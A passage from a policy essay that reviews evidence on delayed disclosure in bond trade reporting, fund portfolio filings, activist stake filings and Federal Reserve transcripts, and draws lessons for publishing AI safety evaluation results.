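| March 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million with a rating of A− or higher |
| April 2003 | 120 bonds rated BBB, for an experiment |
| October 2004 | 9,558 other bonds |
| February 2005 | 3,016 bonds, mostly with low ratings and few trades |

The permitted lag also shrank, from 75 minutes in 2002 to 45, then 30, and finally 15 minutes by July 2005. Large trades in the last group had a longer delay of two business days, or four for the lowest-rated bonds. This exception ended in January 2006, when TRACE began publishing all trades as soon as dealers reported them.

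*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) measured the effect of the first stage using insurance companies' trades. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades became public, and by about 20% for bonds whose trades remained secret. Investors in the second group may have used the published prices of similar bonds to bargain. But costs could also have been falling for an unrelated reason, and comparing the market before and after TRACE can't fully separate the two explanations.

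#### A controlled experiment

Before going further, the regulator asked three economists to design an experiment. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2006), in *Transparency and Liquidity*, formed 90 pairs of BBB bonds, matched by industry, trading frequency, age and time to maturity, and randomly chose one bond from each pair to have its trades published. They added 30 rarely traded bonds, which they compared with a larger group of similar bonds. NASD began publishing trades in these 120 bonds on 14 April 2003 and kept trades in the others secret. The data run until February 2004.

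The economists measured what investors paid dealers from cases where a dealer bought a bond from one customer and soon sold it to another. The dealer's margin averaged $2.35 per $100 of bonds on trades of up to $10,000, but only 50 cents on trades of $1 million or more, presumably because large investors know the market better and can bargain harder.

Margins fell for both the published and unpublished bonds in the 90 pairs, but they fell further for the published bonds in every trade-size group except the largest. For trades of about $100,000 to $250,000, the additional fall was 38 or 22 cents per $100, depending on the method. That would save a customer $760 or $440 on a $200,000 trade. Goldstein and colleagues think customers got better terms because they could now see what others had paid.

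Publication had no significant effect on the cost of trades above $1 million, which dealers worried about most. It also made no detectable difference to the 30 rarely traded bonds. The last published price of such a bond could be weeks old, so it wasn't much use in bargaining. Dealers also tended to pass rarely traded bonds on quickly, so they had less to lose from publication.

After April 2003, average trading volume fell by about 30% in the published bonds and by about a third in their matched partners, so publication was not the likely cause. Without the matched partners as a control group, the fall would have looked like proof that the dealers were right.

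#### The bonds that regulators left until last

Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2019), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, studied the later stages of TRACE using data on 16,854 bonds and about 16 million trades. They compared each group of bonds whose trades were newly published with bonds whose status didn't change, over the 90 days before and after publication began. The cost of buying and reselling a bond fell by 18.5% per transaction across all the later stages, and by 22.9% for the mostly low-rated group added in February 2005.

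However, the number of trades in that last group fell by 71.1%. Total volume did not change significantly, because the trades that disappeared were mainly below $100,000. Supporters of TRACE had expected small investors to benefit most and trade more. Those who still traded these bonds did pay less.

The exact percentage calls for some caution because these bonds traded less than once every three days on average, while some bonds in the comparison group traded 15 times a day. A small proportional change in the busy bonds could change the estimate substantially. Asquith and colleagues report that the result holds when they vary the comparison. The percentage also depends on the measure used. NBER's *The Impact of Greater Transparency in Financial Markets* (2013), a summary of an earlier version of the study, put the fall in trading activity at 41.3%.

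The study also can't show whether the delay of two or four days for large trades in this group was worthwhile, because nearly all the missing trades were too small to qualify. Comparing large trades before and after January 2006, when the exception ended, would test this more directly.

#### Who gained and who lost

Asquith and colleagues estimate that TRACE saved investors $605 million a year and cost dealers $695 million a year in revenue. Dealers therefore had a strong reason to oppose publication even if it did the market no harm. When an AI developer objects to publication, a regulator would likewise need to know whether publication would harm the public or the developer's profits.

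Dealers also provide services that studies of cost can miss, such as research and buying bonds when nobody else will. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, a 2008 review by Hendrik Bessembinder and William Maxwell, concludes that trading became cheaper but that dealers provided fewer and poorer services. Asquith and colleagues note that nearly all the dealers Bessembinder and Maxwell surveyed thought trading had become harder. The dealers were not neutral, but the fall in small trades fits their account.

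Secrecy seems to have protected the less efficient firms in the market for mortgage-backed securities. Schultz and Song found in *Transparency and Dealer Networks* that costs for institutional investors fell after trade reporting began. Costs fell most at dealers on the edge of the market, and those dealers also lost market share.

Publication may also have made bond prices less informative. A bond's credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of default. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) finds that spreads were significantly worse at predicting defaults in the next two years when trades in the bond were public. This fits the futures study and an older argument by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), cited by Frino and colleagues, that people can't earn back what they spend on research if prices reveal too much. If informed traders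 left the bond market for this reason, publication made trading cheaper partly by driving away people who knew more than the dealers.

### Small costs and rare disasters

Economists can detect how a publication rule affects ordinary trading because they have thousands of similar trades to study. Every trade has a price, so researchers can measure a difference of a few cents per $100. They can also compare trades just above and below a threshold, or choose bonds at random. They used these methods to test the dealers' prediction that earlier publication would make trading more expensive, and found it mostly wrong for actively traded securities.

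These methods would not work for harm that is very rare but very severe. Suppose none of Gemmill's 5,987 trades had led to a disaster. A standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases to get a 95% upper limit on the risk, which here is about one in 2,000 per trade. If a disaster cost $10 billion, a risk that size would mean an average loss of $5 million per trade, far more than any saving on the spread. By the same rule, a developer that had published 50 red-team findings without incident could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 6% per finding.

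In March 2020, trading in government bonds seized up around the world until central banks intervened. An average over normal months would provide little evidence of whether dealers withdraw in a crisis. Bakopoulou and Scheicher say it is hard to judge whether Europe should have moved closer to the more open US approach without better evidence on how publication affects dealers.

The harm is also of a different kind. A dealer who loses money because of early publication can charge the next customer more, and that extra charge appears in the data. If someone used a published safeguard weakness to attack a hospital, the attack would harm patients who had no part in the decision to publish, and that harm would not appear in any price. So the finding that London's market coped well without a 90-minute delay is no reason to think publishing an unrepaired weakness is safe.

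The trade studies are more useful for judging commercial objections. If a developer says that an evaluation would reveal too much to rivals, a regulator could copy the TRACE experiment by publishing a random selection of low-risk results early and comparing the effects with those of delayed results. Such an experiment would be hard to justify for dangerous findings.

### How regulators set delays now

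Regulators still give the longest delays to the trades that are hardest to resell. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body for the bond industry, considers trades in less liquid bonds and very large trades the most sensitive (ICMA, 2024). Britain and the European Union both rewrote their rules along these lines.

The British rules took effect on 1 December 2025. The FCA's *Improving transparency for bond and derivatives markets* (2024) describes them as simpler, with fewer delays, while still protecting firms that take on the risk of large trades. The Desk's *Simpler bond liquidity assessments diverge on either side of the Channel* explains that a single grid sorts bonds by issuer type, time to maturity and amount outstanding. The delay then depends on the size of the trade and ranges from none to three months. The regulator first proposed two sets of delays, but the law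 firm Ashurst notes that it settled on three after consulting the industry.

The EU's rules followed on 2 March 2026. They determine whether a government bond is liquid from facts that are easy to check, such as the size of the issue and whether the bond pays a fixed rate of interest. An official at ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told The Desk that the most liquid bonds have higher size thresholds and shorter delays, so that much of each day's trading becomes public by the evening. ESMA reworked the delays after a new analysis of measures such as average daily volume, according to its notice on the proposed rules (ESMA, 2024).

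Daily volume is a sensible basis for the delay because the delay is meant to give dealers time to resell. A trade worth a tenth of a day's volume should be easier to resell than one worth five days' volume. For AI findings, the closest equivalent is how long similar repairs have taken. Regulators can estimate daily volume from records of millions of trades, but developers have published far less about repair times.

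#### Publishing the price before the size

A regulator can delay only part of a trade report. Suppose a dealer buys €80 million of a government bond at €99.40 per €100 of face value. Other investors can use the price to judge what the bond is worth and the size to judge how much the dealer may still have to sell. A regulator can publish the price first and the size later, which gives investors most of the benefit of the report without exposing the dealer's position.

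TRACE similarly publishes the price of a large trade at once but withholds the exact size if it exceeds $1 million for a low-rated bond or $5 million for an investment-grade one. Asquith and colleagues report that, as of 2018, the exact size became public after six months. Bakopoulou and Scheicher describe a comparable limit in the rule that US authorities approved in 2024 for publishing individual trades in the newest Treasury bonds.

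Europe's old rules gave governments much more freedom to withhold details of individual trades in their bonds. Details of about three-quarters of these trades were withheld for four weeks or indefinitely, although regulators often published totals sooner. The revised law ended indefinite delays and set a maximum of six months.

National regulators agreed on only one additional delay for their own governments' bonds, although that maximum would have let them add long ones. ESMA (2026) announced the addition, which applied from 4 May 2026. For medium-sized trades in liquid bonds in the first of its groups, firms may leave out the volume until the end of the trading day, but the normal timetable still applies to the price.

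A developer could split the results of an AI evaluation much as bond trade reports separate price from size. It could publish that testers had broken a safeguard, along with the severity and the date, and hold back the prompts that worked. The separation is less complete than in bonds, however, because just knowing that an attack exists can help people work out where to look.

Publication also helps only those who can use the data. Bakopoulou and Scheicher note that investors make more than 50,000 trades a day in euro-area government bonds, and that several providers publish the data. Analysing the data takes expensive software, so large firms may benefit most. In the United States, TRACE puts all the reports in one place. An auditor comparing AI developers would have the same problem if each company published its results in its own format and on its own website.

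### When two sets of rules cover the same trade

British and EU regulators don't always agree on how liquid a bond is. According to The Desk, a trade in a ten-year German government bond gets a two-week delay under the British rules but 15 minutes under the EU's. Many firms have offices in both places and pass trades between them, so the same trade often has to appear in both systems.

In that case, the shorter delay determines when the trade becomes public, without either regulator having to overrule the other. Suppose a bank's London office sells such a bond to its Paris office at 10:00. The EU report appears by 10:15, and anyone in London can read it. The British report may stay secret for another two weeks, but the details of the trade are already public.

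The same would be true of an AI developer that had to give the same evaluation report to two governments. If one government published it after a month and the other after a year, it would stay secret for only a month. Only details that the faster government hadn't asked for, or had agreed to leave out, would stay secret for longer. Governments that want to keep a dangerous detail secret therefore need to agree on how to treat it, even if their other rules differ.

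Different delays also give firms a reason to move their business. The Desk expects traders to choose between the two systems to conceal their trades and suggests that governments could offer longer delays to attract investors to their bonds. A dealer who wants the full two weeks for a German bond has to keep the whole trade in Britain, even if the best price is in Paris.

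## Portfolio filings: who asks for delay and what they hide

Rules on publishing trades usually set the same delay for everyone who makes a given kind of trade. US rules on reporting portfolios give large investors more choice. They can file at any time within a set period and ask to keep particular holdings secret for longer. Most of the secret holdings eventually become public, so researchers can see who asked for the delay and what they were hiding.

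### Form 13F

An investment manager with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must report its holdings to the SEC on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form becomes public as soon as the manager files it. It leaves out short positions, which are bets that a share will fall, and anything the manager both bought and sold within the quarter.

Congress passed the law behind the form in 1975. *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings* (Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto, 2018) notes that the official commentary on the rule stressed the filings' value to regulators as a historical record, and a 45-day wait does little harm to such a record. But companies now use the filings to find out who owns their shares, and traders use them to copy successful funds.

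Companies would like investment managers to disclose their holdings sooner. In 2013 the exchange operator NYSE Euronext and two associations representing company officials asked the SEC to cut the filing deadline from 45 days to two. The SEC didn't do so, and in 2020 it proposed exempting all managers with less than $3.5 billion from filing. *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings* (Cao, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that company executives, stock exchanges and investors objected strongly, and that the SEC abandoned the plan.

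The form has changed little since. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025), in September 2025 the SEC sought to keep the form in use with the $100 million threshold and required managers to submit confidentiality requests electronically. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists no change to Form 13F, but it does list amendments to a related rule, which would require managers to report short positions. A court found that the SEC hadn't properly justified that rule, and the SEC has postponed it until January 2028.

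### Why managers file late

Christoffersen and colleagues collected about 117,000 quarterly reports from 1999 to 2012 and counted the days between the end of the quarter and the filing. The average was 37 days. One manager in twenty filed within 13 days. Only half of the reports had arrived by day 43, and another third arrived in the next two days.

Managers took longer to file after 2006. They had filed 42% of reports by day 43, down from 47% in the years up to 2006. If they waited only because an accurate report takes about 45 days to prepare, better technology should have shortened the wait. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds that often trade on their own research, waited longest. They had filed 24% of their reports by day 40, compared with 50% for other managers. By the end of the period, roughly 60% of hedge fund reports arrived on day 45 or later, twice the share in the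 early years.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested three possible reasons for waiting.

If a fund bought a share last quarter and plans to buy more, copycats will drive up the price it has to pay, but if it plans to sell, they help by giving it eager buyers. A fund worried about copying should therefore file late when it plans to keep trading in the same direction, and has no need to when it is about to reverse. The economists compared each manager's trades in one quarter with its trades in the next, and found that whether the manager continued or reversed did not predict the delay.

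**Front-running.** Suppose investors withdraw 10% of their money from a $10 billion index fund, which holds shares in fixed proportions. The fund has to sell about $1 billion of shares, and anyone who knows its holdings can predict nearly every sale. This information is useful to a front-runner but not to a copycat, whose own customers haven't withdrawn anything. Managers filed later after large deposits or withdrawals. Withdrawals had the stronger effect, as we would expect, since a fund can buy almost anything with new money but can sell only what it owns. The effect appeared only among index funds and other less active managers, whose trades are the easiest to predict.

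A fund might delay its filing to hide how many votes it has gained. A company decides who may vote at a shareholder meeting by checking who owns its shares on a set day, called the record date. If a hedge fund raises its stake from one million shares to three million between March and June, and the record date is in May, the company may not learn of the extra votes until mid-August. Hedge funds and active managers tended to file later after increasing a stake across a record date. The effect was statistically significant but small, and Christoffersen and colleagues don't think it explains much of the delay.

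Front-running therefore has the best support of the three, but the evidence is about what managers feared, since the study did not observe anyone trading ahead of them. The result on copying is also weaker than it looks, because the test can detect only managers who file earlier in some quarters than in others. It would miss a hedge fund that always fears copycats and so files on day 45 every quarter. Researchers also disagree about whether copying still works after the delay. Some of the studies that Christoffersen and colleagues review find that it is unprofitable, while others find that copycats can do better than the funds they copy once the original funds' fees are deducted.

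### Asking for more than 45 days

A manager who needs more time can ask the SEC for confidential treatment. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, describe the procedure:

1. The manager sends the SEC a request that explains its strategy position by position. It must show why publication would reveal the strategy and harm its business.
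2. It leaves those positions out of its public Form 13F while the SEC considers the request.
3. The SEC approves or refuses the request. In the period they studied, 1999 to 2007, a refusal usually took between two and twelve months.
4. After a refusal, the manager has six business days to publish the positions in an amendment. After an approval, it can usually keep them secret for up to a year, which the SEC may extend, and then files the same kind of amendment.

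A fund can delay disclosure even if the SEC rejects its request for confidentiality. On 14 August 2007 the hedge fund manager D.E. Shaw filed a blank Form 13F and asked the SEC to keep its entire portfolio confidential, arguing that others were copying its strategies or could front-run its large trades. The SEC refused on 19 October. Ten days later the firm published 3,991 positions worth $79 billion, 76 days after the normal deadline.

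Secrecy can also mislead people who don't know about it. In August 1997 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, left its well-known 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo out of its public Form 13F. Investors thought Buffett had sold, and the bank's shares fell by 5.8% within an hour. In fact, Berkshire had reported the stake confidentially. The SEC tightened its conditions for confidentiality the following year.

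#### What the hidden positions were

Hedge funds were about 30% of the institutions in the study but made 56% of the confidential filings. When they filed confidentially, they hid an average of about a third of their portfolio's value, compared with a fifth for investment companies and advisers and a tenth for banks and insurers. Heavy users of confidential filing tended to have large, concentrated portfolios and unusual strategies.

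The hidden shares were more likely to be in companies involved in mergers, or in smaller companies that few analysts followed. In both cases, managers who have done their own research may know something that other investors don't. Over the next twelve months, the hidden positions outperformed the same funds' published ones by 5.2% to 7.5%, depending on the method.

*Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure* (Aragon, Hertzel and Shi, 2013) also found that confidential positions earned unusually high returns while they remained secret. Managers were more likely to request secrecy for shares that are hard to trade in quantity, which are the most exposed to front-running. Protecting a discovery and avoiding front-running are difficult to separate as motives, because a manager who has found an undervalued share wants to buy a lot of it before the price rises. Agarwal and colleagues found that hedge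 funds took almost three times as long to build their hidden positions as their published ones.

Managers weren't using the procedure mainly to hide bad bets, since the hidden shares had generally done well in the months before. But those shares were riskier than the published ones, so some managers may have wanted to look more cautious than they were.

When the SEC refused a request and the manager had to publish within 180 days, the share price rose by about 1% on average. There was no significant rise when managers published other positions after a similar delay. Evidently the refused positions were still news to investors, so at least some of the managers the SEC turned away had something to protect. For a manager who still planned to buy $100 million of such a share, a 1% rise would add about $1 million to the cost.

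### Correcting a filing that was wrong on purpose

A manager can also hide a position without asking permission, by misreporting it and correcting the filing later. If a manager finds a mistake in a Form 13F, it must file a correction, called a restatement. Suppose a manager holds three million shares of a company on 31 March and wants five million. In May it reports only one million. It finishes buying in June, then files a restatement and blames a clerical error.

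Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the filings of 1,550 hedge fund companies between 1999 and 2018. Restatements were as common as confidential filings and covered more shares.

| | Confidential filings | Restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,051 | 2,043 |
| SEC permission needed | Yes | No |
| Average number of holdings | 24 | 72 |
| Funds that filed at least one | 5% | 40% |
| Usual timing | 95% more than a quarter after the quarter-end | Half in the next quarter |

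The affected shares beat the predictions of a standard model of share returns by about 9% a year, which we would not expect if the mistakes were honest. Between the wrong filing and its correction, they beat the model by 0.185% a day. For restatements filed in the next quarter, the difference was 0.422% a day. That is when we would expect a fund to correct the record if it had needed only a few more weeks to finish buying.

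The evidence is weaker for sales. If funds had hidden sales because they expected bad news, the shares should have done badly afterwards, but they didn't. Cao and colleagues suggest that funds made many of these sales just to raise cash, or that funds with bad news about a company preferred to bet against its shares directly.

An average can't show which of the 2,043 restatements were deliberate. Funds may also make more honest mistakes when reporting shares they trade actively, and a skilled fund's most active trades may be its best, which could explain some of the high returns without deceit. This explains less well why the returns were so concentrated in the weeks before the correction. Only 90 of the restatements came with an explanation, such as "wrong file was uploaded".

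Managers had little reason to fear punishment. Cao and colleagues know of no penalty for a restatement. In the one well-known case under the 13F rules, Quattro Global Capital paid $100,000 after filing no reports between 2002 and 2005. An internal SEC review in 2010 found that staff mostly checked filings only after someone had pointed out a problem, except when a filing came with a request for confidential treatment.

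Funds with more refused requests for delay went on to file fewer restatements, so managers do not seem to have responded to a refusal by misreporting the next position instead. Funds whose filings outsiders downloaded more often also filed fewer restatements. Perhaps managers are more careful when they know that someone is reading their filings.

### When mutual funds had to report more often

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of ordinary investors, have separate reporting rules. In 2004 the SEC made them publish their holdings every quarter instead of every six months, with a 60-day delay. According to the SEC's summary of *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* (Agarwal, Mullally, Tang and Yang, 2015), the change made the shares that funds held easier to trade but reduced the returns of funds that had been trading on good information.

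Other investors gained because they could trade more cheaply. The companies that had issued the shares probably gained too, since investors will pay more for a share they can easily sell. The better-informed funds and their customers lost money, and those funds had less reason to pay for research.

Other work in the SEC's review suggests that managers change their behaviour when they know a report is coming. Todd Gormley and colleagues (2022) found that funds alter their trades before a quarterly reporting date to disguise their plans, which makes prices less accurate around that date. Xiangang Xin and colleagues (2024) found that more frequent reports led unskilled managers to do more window dressing (rearranging a portfolio just before the reporting date to make it look better). The same reports also helped investors identify these managers sooner.

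Many funds don't seem to need the delay. About 56% of the portfolio reports available for US stock funds at the end of 2019 were voluntary monthly reports. A common deadline therefore protects the funds that want secrecy while letting the others disclose earlier.

In 2024 the SEC decided to publish every fund's holdings monthly. An industry group challenged the decision in court, and the SEC postponed the change until November 2027. In 2026 it proposed returning to quarterly publication, arguing in part that artificial intelligence makes it easier to work out a fund's strategy from its holdings. If so, the same 60-day delay gives a fund less protection than it did in 2004. The SEC had no measurements of this effect and asked the public for concrete examples.

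### Tips before a Schedule 13D filing

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a US company has to disclose the stake, and confidential treatment doesn't apply. Investors who want to influence the company file a Schedule 13D. Until recently they had ten days to do so after crossing 5%, and could keep buying shares in the meantime.

Many of these filings come from activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and then campaign to change how it is run. The share price tends to jump when the campaign becomes public. In the University of Northern Iowa's *Ten Days for Trading*, the economist Ryan Flugum examines 4,341 filings by 590 activists between 1994 and 2020. An investor who bought the shares 20 days before the filing and sold them 20 days after it would have made about 5.2% on average, almost all of it after the filing.

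During the ten days, an activist can therefore give a friendly investor something valuable just by naming the company. If the investor buys $50 million of shares, a 5.2% gain is worth $2.6 million. In return, the investor can vote for the activist's board candidates. The people who sold to the investor would have got a better price by waiting a week.

#### Evidence from download records

In *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* (2022), Flugum, Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther looked for evidence of such tips. Investors who receive a tip will probably want to read the company's accounts, which are in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The SEC records the internet addresses that download each document. The researchers matched these addresses to particular investors, using records from February 2003 to June 2017 (Whyte, *Investors Seem to Know About Activist Campaigns Before They Happen*, 2020).

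CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) describes an example from 2015, with the names changed, in which an activist made its last purchase nine days before filing. The day after that purchase, another hedge fund, which had shown no interest in the company for months, downloaded the company's financial statements. The shares rose by 7% the day after the filing.

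One such download could easily be a coincidence. The economists therefore looked for investors who repeatedly downloaded information about the same activist's targets in the days before the activist filed. They found a number of these investor-activist pairs, though Flugum calls them relatively infrequent. These investors tended to buy shares before the price jumped. Activists with such connections also got more support from other shareholders and were more likely to get their candidates elected.

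This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody recorded the conversations. Two funds with similar tastes might study the same companies, and a good trader might notice heavy buying. But it would be odd for shared tastes to repeatedly lead one fund to a company in the few days between another fund's purchase and its announcement. The extra votes also fit an exchange of favours, although activists with a good case may simply find it easier to win over other investors.

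#### A shorter wait

In 2011 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz asked the SEC to cut the ten-day deadline to one day and to temporarily stop investors from buying more shares after they crossed 5%. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2016 would also have shortened the deadline, but it didn't pass. In October 2023 the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* reduced it to five business days, normally a week.

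The change shortens the period by only about three days. In the 2015 example, the other fund started reading the accounts one day after the activist's last purchase, so it would still have had most of a week to buy under the new rule. A shorter period does reduce how much a tipped investor can buy without moving the price. The download records end six years before the rule changed, so they can't show whether tips have become less common.

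The SEC also considered rewriting its definition of a group. When investors act as a group, the 5% threshold applies to their combined stake, and all of them must report. If an activist with 4% of a company and a friend with 2% counted as a group, they would have to file at once, even though each holds less than 5%. The SEC chose to publish guidance and leave the text of the rule unchanged, according to Gensler (2023) in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership*. Under the guidance, an investor who passes on a tip and one who trades on it may have formed a group, according to JD Supra's *SEC Amends Deadlines and Other Rules for Reporting Beneficial Ownership*.

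Any delay in publishing AI evaluations would create the same temptation. A developer or outside tester who knew about a damaging result could tell a favoured investor or customer months before the public found out. A list of everyone who has seen the result would make leaks easier to trace, and a shorter delay would make early access less valuable.

### Telling a real need from an excuse

Outsiders often can't distinguish a good reason for secrecy from a bad one. A manager who has spent months researching a small company will want to hide its position until it has finished buying, and so will a manager who has received an illegal tip about a merger. Both positions will probably rise in value, so we can't tell from the high returns on hidden shares which kind of manager was hiding them. Outsiders face the same problem when an AI company blacks out part of a safety report, because the omission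 may protect the public or only the company.

Someone who can read the withheld material therefore has to judge each request. Two features of the SEC's procedure are worth copying. Managers have to justify every position separately, which makes it harder to hide a whole portfolio on the grounds that a few holdings are sensitive. The SEC is also more likely to refuse managers whose earlier requests it has refused, so a weak request can hurt a manager's chances of approval later.

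The weakest part of the procedure is the wait for a decision. If a reviewer takes six months to refuse a request, every applicant gets six months of secrecy. The SEC could in principle publish first and decide later, which would reduce some managers' profits, but a reviewer of dangerous AI findings couldn't, because dangerous instructions can't be withdrawn once they are published. It would need enough technical staff to decide quickly, perhaps within days for passages that are plainly harmless.

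Mutual funds can also delay some disclosures without anyone's approval. The SEC lets a fund report up to 5% of its portfolio as "miscellaneous securities" and keep the details secret for up to a year, provided it hasn't already disclosed them. A $2 billion fund can hide $100 million without giving a reason. The limit works because the SEC can measure a portfolio in dollars. A similar limit would do little to restrain an AI developer, which could hide its worst result by withholding one sentence of a 200-page report.

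Reports should also show where something is missing. Investors misread the Wells Fargo omission as a sale, and readers of an evaluation report might likewise assume that the developer never ran a missing test, or that the model passed it. A short note saying what the test covered and when the developer will publish the result would usually prevent this. For a few findings, even the subject may be too revealing, and the reviewer would then have to approve a vaguer description.

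Reviewing requests for delay does not catch developers who never make one. A company could publish a reassuring score, release its model, and correct the score three months later, blaming a spreadsheet error. To make this riskier, the reviewer could compare a random sample of published results with the original test records. It could also require a written explanation for every correction and look more closely at companies whose errors usually make their models seem safer.

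Finally, someone has to check the reviewer. Economists could judge the SEC's decisions only because managers eventually had to publish the positions they had hidden, including those the SEC allowed them to hide. If an AI developer's redactions never expire, outsiders will be unable to tell whether the reviewer was too generous. For material too dangerous ever to publish, a second reviewer could re-examine a sample of old decisions and publish how often it disagreed.

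## Central-bank records: does late publication still hold people to account?

Most of the positions that fund managers leave out of their public filings become public within about a year, but the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) keeps transcripts of its interest-rate meetings secret for five years. By then nobody can reverse the decision or trade ahead of it. Late publication can still matter if people at the meeting expect it and change what they say. Economists can look for such a change because Fed policymakers believed for years that nobody would ever read their exact words, then suddenly learned that the public would.

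### How the transcripts came to light

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. It has 19 members when full: seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting.

Staff taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased afterwards. Staff did reuse the tapes, but since 1976 they had kept typed transcripts. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, revealed that the transcripts existed in October 1993, under pressure from Congress. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

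Greenspan told Congress that members of the Federal Open Market Committee needed to try out half-formed ideas, and warned that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Supporters of publication expected members to prepare better if outsiders would eventually judge their work, and both predictions could be right.

### Better preparation and less argument

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what members said in the four years before and after the change. It follows the 19 people who were on the committee at the time and uses software to sort their words into topics.

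Each meeting had two main parts. Members first described the state of the economy, which they had spent weeks studying. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded. Extra preparation should therefore be easiest to detect in the first part, and reluctance to disagree in the second.

After the change, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out longer prepared remarks and argued less.

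Comparing the two periods can mislead because the economy also changed between them. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. So the economists also compared newcomers with veterans, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publication. Both groups attended the same meetings, so a change in the economy can't easily explain why newcomers reacted more.

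The table shows how the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed changed after 1993. The percentages are relative to the average member before the change.

| Newcomers compared with veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
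| Choice of topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that others hadn't, but they became quieter once Greenspan had stated his position.

To judge the overall effect, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by whether colleagues went on to discuss the topics they had raised. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on the measure. They conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But a member can influence the discussion and still be wrong, and the economists don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

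They also repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing had happened. As expected, they found almost no statistically significant effects. However, the estimated rise in newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy was about as large as in the real test, though too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The 48% in the table is therefore weaker evidence of better preparation than it looks. The corresponding result for the policy discussion held up better. The finding on disagreement is also fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant when the software sorts the words into 70 topics instead of 40.

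### When members stopped disagreeing

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already studied the same change. They examined 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. They looked at what members said because formal votes conceal most disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes did.

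Those two figures come from *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), which covers 347 meetings. The paper counts members as disagreeing if they recommended an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's proposal. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, their disagreement rate fell by about ten percentage points, and the presidents' fell by less than half as much.

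Less disagreement isn't necessarily harmful. A member who always wants higher rates will disagree often, but colleagues learn little about the economy from those objections. Iaryczower and colleagues built a model in which members have such leanings, have imperfect information about the economy, and want outsiders to think them competent and unbiased. They estimate that publication led members to suppress their leanings, which made recommendations more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms, and more accurate on balance over the whole period.

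Nobody can observe the correct interest rate, so the model's estimates of which recommendations were right are less certain than the count of disagreements. But they show how a committee could disagree less and still give better advice.

Publication also made regional presidents pay more attention to their own regions. In a simulation based on the later meetings, when unemployment in a typical president's region rises from three percentage points below the national rate to just over three points above it, the president's recommended interest rate falls from 0.14 points above the committee's choice to 0.14 points below. In the earlier meetings, the link between regional unemployment and the recommended rate was not statistically significant. If presidents were trying to impress local readers, publication made them more accountable to those readers, but possibly at the expense of the country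 as a whole.

Calomiris (2020) says that members also negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Greenspan's growing dominance might explain some of this decline. The chair could also talk privately more easily with governors, who worked in the same buildings. When Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, their main results became stronger, so private talks probably don't explain those results.

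### What to record and how long to wait

Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed who helped plan its response in 1993, thinks publication somewhat impeded discussion but made members prepare more. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, puts more weight on the harm. According to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he said in a 2023 interview that policymakers hedge because they "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight".

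After reviewing the Bank of England's practices in 2014, Warsh recommended recording only the final round, in which members explain their votes. The Bank adopted this approach. Its committee debates freely on the first day, unrecorded. On the second day, members explain their positions, mostly from prepared scripts, and the Bank publishes that transcript after eight years. Hansen and colleagues favour this division because members have done most of their thinking before the second day, so recording it should encourage preparation without stifling debate.

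Because one day goes unrecorded, outsiders can no longer check how members reached their views. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed, told Reuters that suspicion would grow as soon as people learned that the recorder was off.

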